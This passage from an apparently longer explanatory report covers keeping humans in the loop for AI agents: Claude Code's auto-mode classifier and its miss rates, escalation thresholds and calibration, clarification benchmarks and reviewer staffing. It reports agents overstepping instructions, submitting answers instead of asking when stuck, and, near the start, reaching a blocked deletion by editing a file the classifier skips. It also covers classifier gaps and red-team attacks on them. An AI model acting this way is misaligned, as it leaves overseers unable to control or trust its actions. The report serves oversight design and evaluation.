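Part of the gap comes from file edits, which skip the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files, which had the same effect in the test. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unsafe. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Auto mode's designers had assumed that edits inside a project were harmless.

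The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined, mainly, it seems, because the cases were harder. A person had already objected to each of Anthropic's 52 actions, either an employee who refused it or someone who flagged it later. In AmPermBench, an unsafe action may differ from a safe one only in the owner's initial at the end of a job's name, and the classifier doesn't receive the list of jobs that would show which action is safe. False alarms were also more common because even the safe actions were deletions, cancellations and restarts, whereas most everyday actions are plainly harmless. Ji and colleagues say their results do not contradict Anthropic's.

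When a request concerned a high-impact system, the classifier in effect applied a stricter threshold. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

The test ran each request once, on one model and in simulated environments. Another language model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in daily use, but they show that its miss rate depends heavily on the task. Vague instructions also cause problems beyond Claude Code. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used 69 kinds of task based on documented incidents and software behaviour, and found that agents built on various models overstepped their instructions.

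### Later changes to auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, after an experiment in which it stopped many more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists several changes to the classifier. The classifier now has a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Users must leave auto mode or type the command themselves to run one. The classifier also checks facts about the environment that the original version lacked: whether code is going to a public or private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

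Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The test attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% cannot be compared with the earlier 17% for overeager actions.

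*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used a recent version of Claude Code as a baseline, notes that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier. An operator whose project files control live systems should add its own rule for edits to those files.

### Rules for an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an agent handles 30,000 refunds a month, and a review again costs £2. The operator first lists what the agent may never do: pay anyone except the original payer, refund more than the customer paid, or change its own limits. It then writes four fixed triggers and one based on confidence. A wrong refund costs roughly the amount refunded, so the confidence below which the agent escalates rises with the amount: 80% for a £10 refund, 95% for £40 and 98% for £100.

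For a trial month, every refund that meets a trigger goes to a person. The operator counts each refund under the first trigger it meets. The results below are invented. They assume that reviewers catch every error and that a wrong refund averages £350 in the first row and £40 in the others.

| First trigger met | Refunds | Wrong | Cost of review | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above £200 | 300 | 15 | £600 | £5,250 |
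| Order already refunded once | 120 | 48 | £240 | £1,920 |
| Return period has expired | 200 | 50 | £400 | £2,000 |
| Account less than a month old | 1,500 | 15 | £3,000 | £600 |
| Confidence below the threshold | 600 | 60 | £1,200 | £2,400 |

Only 5% of the refunds above £200 were wrong, so this trigger would fail the 20% test that the American panel used in 2011. It still prevents the largest loss because each error is expensive. The confidence trigger also saves more than it costs, but it would just break even if reviewers caught only half of the errors.

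The trigger for new accounts loses £2,400 a month. Like the car-crash criteria in Norway, it identifies a real risk but applies to too many harmless cases. The operator could keep the trigger but have software first compare each of these refunds with the delivery record, at 5p a check. If the software sent 150 refunds for review, including 12 of the 15 wrong ones, the checks and reviews would cost £375 and prevent £480 of losses.

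The revised rules are:

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Block | The refund is on the list of actions the agent may never take |
| Ask a person | The total returned on the order would exceed £200, the order already has a refund, or the return period has expired |
| Check the delivery record, and ask a person if it doesn't match | The account is less than a month old |
| Ask a person | The agent's confidence is below the threshold for that amount |
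| Pay the refund | No other rule applies |

The spending limit covers the total refunded on an order because an agent that cannot pay £300 at once might otherwise make two payments of £150. The limit should also include vouchers and store credit. Otherwise the agent could use them to get round it without bad intent, as Claude did by editing files.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing that such limits block unapproved actions and allow approved ones. Here the operator would attempt a £300 refund without approval and confirm that the payment system rejects it. The operator would then approve the refund and confirm that it goes through, but that a larger refund or one to a different card still fails. These tests should be repeated whenever someone changes the agent's tools or permissions, since the old rules may not cover a new way to send money.

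## Testing and training the agent's judgement of when to ask

The refund agent's last trigger sends a case to a person when the agent's confidence is too low for the amount at stake. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the refunds it is 95% confident in are right. The agent must also act sensibly on its confidence, because a model can estimate its accuracy fairly well and still escalate far too often or too rarely.

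### How eight models decided whether to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both abilities in eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted choices people had made: whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated more highly. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, served as a side check, and the models escalated at least 68% of these dilemmas.

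In each test, the model made a prediction in one turn, then saw it in the next and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The scenario came with a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The hint gave the model an outside estimate of its accuracy, so the researchers could study its willingness to act separately from its own beliefs about that accuracy.

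An escalation curve shows how often a model escalates at each level of accuracy. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line predicted escalation half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
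| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. At the other extreme, GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction only slightly better than a coin toss. Caution did not consistently increase or decrease with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. Several curves also rose and fell instead of sloping steadily down, so a single threshold only roughly summarises a model's behaviour.

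None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how to weigh errors against reviews. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have unintentionally lowered the escalation threshold by 38 percentage points.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint points to 85% accuracy, its implied estimate is 85%. As noted earlier, 66% of these estimates were too high. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

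An overconfident model can still have a high threshold for acting. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but also had one of the two highest thresholds. An operator therefore has to measure a model's confidence and its threshold separately.

### Stating the costs and training the model

The researchers next tried to move the model's threshold to 75%, the right level when an error is four times as bad as a review. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when its accuracy was below 75% or acted when its accuracy was above it.

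| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating made almost no difference. Letting it reason at length improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so its choices got no better. They improved substantially only when Qwen was both told this ratio and allowed to reason about it. GPT-5-mini improved when told only the ratio, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning.

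Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Any figure in that range leads to escalation at a cost ratio of 50, where the threshold is 98%, and to action at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%. At a ratio of 4, the choice depends on the true figure, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

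A deployed agent is usually in this second situation, because nobody tells it how often it is right about cases like the one it is handling. The near-perfect score shows that training can teach a model to apply a threshold, not that the model can estimate its own reliability. Even the 84% score overstates how well the model does this, because it includes cost ratios at which a poor estimate does no harm. An operator can supply the missing information by measuring the agent's accuracy on each kind of case and including that figure in its instructions.

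### Confidence in a whole task

These experiments involved single predictions, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, another copy of the same model inspected the proposed fix and estimated the chance it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but it solved 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's average was 77% and it solved 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% and it solved 27%.

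Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct. Using a set of attempts labelled as successes or failures, software can estimate how often the agent succeeds at each level of stated confidence and replace the stated figure with that rate. One such method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to the data and reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1.

Recalibration cannot make the agent better at telling its successes from its failures, an ability known as discrimination. If the agent gives both good and bad fixes about 73% confidence, recalibration will lower both to about 35%, and the operator still won't know which to send to a reviewer. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a random success has a higher confidence score than a random failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. The three models scored between 51% and 58%.

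Kaddour and colleagues got somewhat better results by telling the second copy to look for bugs. The share of failed attempts that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. Discrimination rose from 55% to 64% for Claude but did not improve for GPT. With only 100 tasks, the gain for Claude could be due to chance. The more sceptical review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23, still far less than a programmer's time.

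Doubts that arose partway through a task were no more informative. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve. A rule to call a person whenever confidence dropped sharply would have interrupted successful attempts about as often as failed ones.

An agent's confidence in each step isn't enough to calculate its chance of completing the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the two chances gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if the steps succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last, average and lowest confidence as summaries of a run, and *Agentic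 Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the whole run instead of only the final action.

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed. In all four combinations of model and task, the agents became more overconfident as the run went on. On simulated household chores of up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points over the last ten. Averaging over the whole run would partly cancel these errors and hide the overconfidence in the late steps, when a warning matters most.

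On the same chores, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's confidence, because failing runs tended to take more steps. The step count had a discrimination score of 76%, compared with 53% for Qwen's stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence scored 29%, so relying on it would have been worse than guessing. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that took about three steps each, its confidence was more informative than the step count. An operator should therefore check whether a simple rule, such as calling a person after 30 steps, works better than asking the agent how confident it is.

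### When to stop during a task

An agent that is unsure partway through a task can hand over immediately or continue and learn more. Mathematicians call this choice an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies the idea to a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger model rather than a person, but the reasoning is similar.

At each step the agent updates *b*, its estimated chance of finishing the task correctly. Let *q* be the chance that whoever takes over will succeed, *c* the cost of the handover, *L* the cost of a wrong result, and *w* the cost of the agent's remaining work. Handing over then has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and finishing alone costs *w* + (1 − *b*)*L*. The agent should hand over when:

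*b* < *q* − *c*/*L* + *w*/*L*

If a person would be right 90% of the time, the handover costs £2, an error costs £40 and the remaining work costs £1, then the threshold is 87.5%. If no work remains, the threshold is 85%, the same as the earlier threshold for a person who redoes the task.

This rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, so it ignores the option of handing over later. Shaikh includes that option by working backwards from the last step. He first finds the choice with the lowest loss at the last step for every possible value of *b*. He then uses those losses to decide whether it is worth waiting for one more step of evidence at the step before, and so on back to the start.

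In a simulation where extra steps carried a small penalty, the simple rule handed over 68% of tasks and got 93.4% of all answers right. The backward calculation handed over 40% and got 96.0% right. It kept the threshold between 2% and 8% for most of the run, so the agent gave up early only on tasks it had almost no chance of getting right. It raised the threshold to 75% at the end.

Waiting like this is safe in the simulation because a wrong answer does no harm until the agent delivers it. An agent that sends emails or deletes files along the way can cause damage while it gathers evidence. It may also lose the chance to recover by waiting, as Lin and colleagues point out. In their household tests, Qwen's first mistake came about a third of the way through a run on average, and its stated confidence in the mistaken action averaged 86%. Only 10% of runs with a mistake succeeded. Operators should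 therefore let an agent wait only while its work is reversible.

Bad estimates also limit how well a stopping rule can work. Shaikh proves that, under the simple rule, the extra cost is at most *L*, the cost of an error, times the average gap between the estimated and true chance of success. If errors cost £40 and estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average, the extra cost is at most £4 per task. In another simulation, 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail produced the same signals as tasks it would complete. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over fewer tasks even though it needed more help.

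The method has had one small test with real models. A small coding model passed a task to a larger one as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. It handed over 37% of 257 tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Together the models solved 74.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. They used about the same computing power because the small model stopped early on many attempts that were going to fail.

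This test used a constant threshold, so it shows that stopping early can be worthwhile but not that the backward calculation improves on a simpler rule. Handing over to a person also takes more time and effort than handing over to a larger model, since the person may take hours to respond and must first understand the unfinished work. The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed, so *q* should be estimated from the difficult tasks an agent would hand over, not from all tasks.

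### Asking for missing information

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice when they lack a fact that only a person can provide. It has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five planted gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which supplies the missing fact if the question addresses a gap and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

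Most of the gaps came to light only after the agent had started work, so asking every question at the start would have missed them. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

The benchmark measures recall and precision, which correspond to rates defined earlier. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, or 1 minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of questions that address a gap, or 1 minus the unnecessary share. The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and has an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

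On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 39% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex missed 86%. Nearly half of each model's questions were unnecessary. Claude solved 91% of these tasks when it had all the facts from the start, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. It sometimes stated in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer instead of asking.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Both recall and precision improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. Under this scoring, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, even without the final reward. An operator whose reviewers are busy would want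 a larger penalty.

Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 came first with 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.3, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. Progress has not been steady. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, below its predecessor's 41.7, though a difference that small could be chance. The benchmark counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but a deployed agent usually gets only one. Every task also contains gaps, so a high score doesn't show that an agent will avoid needless questions when its instructions are complete.

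Missing information is especially dangerous when an agent controls live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* varied the wording of requests to make 2,208 prompts, with permission checks turned off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs. They acted almost as often when the wording placed the action on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

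### Why frequent questions are not evidence of good timing

The best field data on agents' questions comes from Claude Code. Anthropic found that it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

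These figures are encouraging, but we can't tell from them whether Claude stopped at the right moments, because agents that ask equally often can differ in which decisions they ask about. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 decisions, of which 100 need a person, and each asks 100 questions. If one asks at random, it will catch about 10 of the decisions that need a person, while the other might catch 80.

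*CLEAT* (2026) tested several methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions. It found that some methods asked about the vague instructions equally often but differed considerably in how accurately they judged whether to ask.

An agent can better judge when to ask a question by checking whether the answer would change the result. *CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent write programs based on different possible answers and compare how they behave. If the programs all behave alike, the agent doesn't need to ask the user. The method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same model. It suits code better than emails or payments because an agent can run code safely in isolation.

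### Testing an agent before deployment

An operator can test an agent's judgement on past decisions that reviewers have labelled with the right action and whether a person was needed. The test set should include routine decisions in about their normal proportion and some requests with facts deliberately removed. The agent handles these cases in a copy of the real system, where it can do no damage. For each decision, the operator records the agent's proposed action, its confidence and whether it escalated.

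The next step is to build a reliability table, which compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. This invented example covers 1,000 refunds of £40 each, with the escalation threshold at 95%.

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 80–89% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 90–94% | 250 | 215 | 86% |
| 95–98% | 300 | 270 | 90% |
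| 99–100% | 200 | 198 | 99% |

An agent that trusted its stated confidence would pay the 300 refunds in the fourth row without asking. The 30 errors among them would cost £1,200, while reviewing all 300 would cost £600, so the operator should raise the cutoff to a stated confidence of 99%. The true error rate in that row is plausibly between 7% and 14%, so chance is unlikely to explain why it exceeds the 5% at which review pays for itself. The operator could be less sure if the row had only 30 refunds and three errors.

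Accuracy in the table also rises with confidence, so the confidence scores help somewhat to separate right decisions from wrong ones. If accuracy had been about 87% in every row, no confidence cutoff would have helped, and the operator would have needed a different trigger for escalation.

For tasks with many steps, the operator should make separate tables for early and late steps and compare the agent's confidence with a simple step count. The test can be small. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration, and 200 almost always were. The operator should fit any correction on one part of the data and check it on another, because checking it on the same data would make it look better than it is.

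An escalation curve then shows how the agent acts on its confidence. The operator groups cases by type and compares the agent's accuracy on each type with how often it escalates. Suppose the agent handles 99% of late-delivery refunds correctly and escalates 5% of them, but handles only 85% of partial returns correctly and escalates 20%. It should be escalating nearly all of the partial returns. If software applies the threshold, the operator can adjust the cutoff for partial returns. If the agent itself decides when to escalate, the operator can state the costs and the agent's measured accuracy in the instructions, allow it to reason, and run the test again.

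The operator should repeat the whole test whenever the model changes, including when a supplier updates it under the same name. Changes to the harness matter too, because *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that agents in different harnesses held back in different ways. The operator can reuse the reviewers' labels for the right action but must collect the agent's answers, confidence and escalations again. Until the results are in, the new model can run alongside the old one, proposing actions without carrying them out.

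## Working out how many escalations people can handle

A threshold can suit each decision and still produce more escalations than reviewers have time to handle. Reviewer time is fixed until the operator hires more reviewers, so the operator has to compare it with the escalation load, which is the number of escalations in a period multiplied by the average time each one takes to review.

The agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and escalates 400 of them creates 40 hours of review a day if each review takes 6 minutes on average. A reviewer who spends 70% of an 8-hour shift deciding has 5.6 hours a day for reviews, so the operator needs 7.1 reviewers, or 8 in practice.

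If the operator makes the agent more cautious, so that it escalates 1,500 decisions a day and misses only 10, the load rises to 150 hours and the team has to grow to 27. Each of the 20 extra catches takes 55 more escalations, or five and a half hours of review. At the earlier rate of £2 for three minutes, each catch costs £220, which is worth paying to stop the agent deleting a database but not to stop it overpaying a customer by £40.

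### How busy a reviewer can be

The 70% is a planning assumption. Research on people who supervise robots supports leaving some slack but doesn't establish that figure. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings ran a simulation with 74 participants and measured utilisation, the share of time each person was busy. Vehicles waited longer for attention when their operator was busier. A model of operator capacity that included this effect predicted performance more accurately than one without it. A plan that assumes people respond at the same pace however busy they are will therefore be too optimistic.

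Breaks also use up part of the shift. Driverless-vehicle companies employ remote assistants to answer questions from their vehicles, which is similar to reviewing escalations. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to US senator Edward Markey. May Mobility told the same senator that its assistants get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. They are available for 6 hours 55 minutes between 9:45 am and 6 pm, or 84% of the time. With the same share of breaks, a reviewer who spends 70% of an 8-hour shift making decisions is busy for about 83% of their time at the desk.

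### Why waits grow so quickly

Escalations don't arrive at even intervals. When two arrive together, one has to wait, and a busy reviewer has few gaps in which to catch up. For a single reviewer, if requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is:

wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 6-minute reviews, the wait is 6 minutes at 50% utilisation, 14 minutes at 70%, 54 minutes at 90% and nearly two hours at 95%. Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more reviews done but doubles the wait.

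A team with a shared queue does much better because each request goes to whoever is free first. The table shows results from the standard formula for such a queue, given 400 requests spread over 8 hours, which is enough work to keep five people constantly busy.

| Reviewers at their desks | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 1 minute |
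| 8 | 63% | 20 seconds |

With breaks like May Mobility's, a team of eight typically has six or seven people at their desks. That is enough on an average day but leaves little spare capacity for a busy hour. If requests arrived 50% faster, seven people could not keep up. Even with all eight at their desks, each would be busy 94% of the time and the average wait would approach 10 minutes.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent. Copies of the same agent can badly violate that assumption, because an unfamiliar situation may make them all send requests at once.

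### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog.

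According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide two months later. If the same number had been working that day and all the cars had stalled at once, each assistant would have had 21 cars to help. Even at one minute per car, the last car would have waited 21 minutes, with nobody left to help cars in other cities.

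Waymo had written its confirmation rules for a smaller fleet. It later began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help. An operator can check for the same weakness in advance by asking what would happen if every copy of its agent met the same problem within the same ten minutes. A changed web page or an expired password could cause this as easily as a power cut.

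### What the agent should do while it waits

Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, objects that such plans assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. Stopping can also cause harm when hundreds of vehicles do it at once, even if it would be safe for one.

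A software agent can usually wait safely for a human's answer, because a file that nobody deletes stays where it is. The agent can hold the doubtful action, along with anything that depends on it, and continue with separate work that is easy to reverse. Each request should have a deadline and state what the agent will do if nobody answers by then. For an irreversible action, silence should never count as approval. If delay would do harm, as with a payment due that afternoon, the request should go to a second person well before the deadline.

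An agent sometimes finds the answer while waiting for a reviewer. Waymo's letter to Markey reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a human assistant replies. Withdrawing such requests saves reviewers' time. But an agent that can withdraw any request can also wrongly decide that it doesn't need a check, so only a person should be able to close a request that a fixed trigger raised.

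An approval can also be out of date by the time it arrives. If a reviewer approves a refund two hours after the agent asked, a colleague may have already paid it, so the agent should check the facts again before acting. Driverless cars similarly check the advice they receive, but the check can fail. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

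### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give the original version:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. If a coding agent works for 54 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, its fan-out is 10, meaning one person can handle 10 such agents, because the other nine work while the person deals with one.

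Ten agents would fill every minute of the person's hour. The formula assumes that requests never overlap, that the person is never idle while a machine needs help, and that they always attend to the right one. Nehme and Cummings point out that these assumptions cannot hold, and describe a later version that adds the time spent waiting in the queue and waiting for the person to notice a problem to the interaction time. If the coding agents wait 8 minutes in the queue and another 4 for the person to notice them, fan-out drops to 54 ÷ 18 + 1, which is 4.

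Neither version measures whether the person's decisions are good. Cutting the interaction time from 6 minutes to 3 raises the original fan-out from 10 to 19, whether the reviewer has become quicker or stopped reading. Both versions also assume that the machines are all alike, but someone who moves between a billing agent and a coding agent needs extra time to recall what each was doing.

Claude Code's auto mode greatly increases neglect time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the remaining interruptions took no longer to handle, that increase would raise the fan-out in the example from 10 to 82. They probably do take longer, because auto mode removes the easy ones. An engineer quoted in the article usually keeps three or four sessions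 open.

### How many cars each Waymo assistant serves

The best public staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which states that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars were providing over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, so Waymo had at most 1.8 minutes of assistant time per ride. That includes time spent waiting for requests and dealing with collisions.

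These figures don't show how busy the assistants were, because all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Some of the 3,000 cars would also have been parked or charging at any moment, so each assistant was serving fewer than 43 active cars.

The ratio is already out of date. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars by October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the help each car needs by 85%. Waymo does report in its letter that requests per mile have fallen as the software improved, and that it plans staffing from forecasts by city and time of day.

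An operator can't use the ratio of 43 to 1 for another kind of agent. A Waymo assistant typically answers within seconds, but someone checking a code change has to understand it first. The table below gives a rough range for different kinds of review, based on assumed rather than measured review times. The lower figure in each range uses the longer review time and a reviewer who spends half of an 8-hour shift deciding. The higher figure uses the shorter time and 70% of the shift.

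| Kind of review | Assumed time | Reviews per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one clearly described action | 1–2 minutes | 120–336 |
| Checking an action against records, such as a refund | 3–6 minutes | 40–112 |
| Reviewing a plan or a code change | 15–30 minutes | 8–22 |
| Taking over an unfinished task | 45–90 minutes | 2–7 |

The highest figures show how many requests a reviewer has time for, not how many they can judge well, because attention declines long before the 300th request. An operator should replace the assumed times with its own, measured from when the reviewer opens a request to when they record a decision. It should use the mean rather than the median, because a few very long reviews can take up much of the day.

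### Over-triage when capacity is fixed

Over-triage is more dangerous after a bombing than on an ordinary night, because it can occupy a surgeon when another patient will die without surgery. Surgeons have argued for two decades about how many deaths this causes.

The argument depends on critical mortality, the death rate among critically injured survivors. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, explains why the overall death rate is misleading. After the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 7 of the 112 initial survivors died, or 6.3%. But all seven were among the 19 with critical injuries, so critical mortality was 37%.

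Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues plotted critical mortality against over-triage for attacks between 1969 and 2007 in a 2008 commentary, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* Critical mortality was generally higher where over-triage was higher. They attribute this to people wrongly labelled critical competing with the critically injured for staff and equipment. Figures for two attacks in *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* (Neeki, DuMontier and colleagues, 2021) fit that explanation. After the London bombings of 2005, where doctors and paramedics sorted casualties together, over-triage was 35% and critical mortality was 15%. After the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, where firefighters and ambulance crews did most of the sorting, over-triage was 70% and critical mortality was 38%.

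Such comparisons can't separate the effect of over-triage from the effects of other differences between the attacks. Frykberg attributes the high critical mortality in Beirut to the force of the explosion and the collapse of the building. Six of the seven people who died had also waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment.

Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a simulation to try to isolate the effect of over-triage on mortality among critical patients. Over-triage could raise or lower mortality, depending on its cause. Crews who label more people critical may find more of those who really are, which can save lives even though over-triage rises. An influx of people with minor injuries also raises over-triage, but without this benefit. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity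 mattered more than the rate of over-triage.

Armstrong and colleagues objected that the model had casualties arriving in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens, and tied each emergency bay to an operating theatre, though few critical patients need surgery. The model also treated triage as a single decision, whereas hospitals sort patients again at each stage and correct earlier mistakes. Hupert and colleagues replied that adding people with minor injuries did increase deaths in their model, but how much depended on the number of treatment bays available for the critically injured.

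The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because both accept that over-triage can kill once treatment capacity runs short. The historical data are too limited to show how often this has happened. The simulation's emphasis on capacity seems more useful to an operator, because the same rate of unnecessary escalation can be harmless with 27 reviewers and disastrous with 8.

In the running example, eight reviewers can handle 448 six-minute requests a day. If the cautious agent sends them 1,500 and they work in order of arrival, they will reach 30% of the requests, including about 27 of the 90 that need a human. The less cautious agent sends only 400, so the reviewers can read them all, including the 70 that need a human. If unanswered requests go ahead by default, the extra caution raises the number of decisions that needed a human but didn't get one from 30 to 73. If the agent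 holds unanswered requests instead, more than a thousand tasks a day will stall.

Reviewers could avoid much of this loss by taking the most dangerous requests first, as emergency departments do. After the blackout, Waymo told San Francisco officials that it had created a triage-type system. Someone should also re-sort the queue during the day, because a request that was harmless at nine may be urgent by noon.

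### Setting the threshold from capacity

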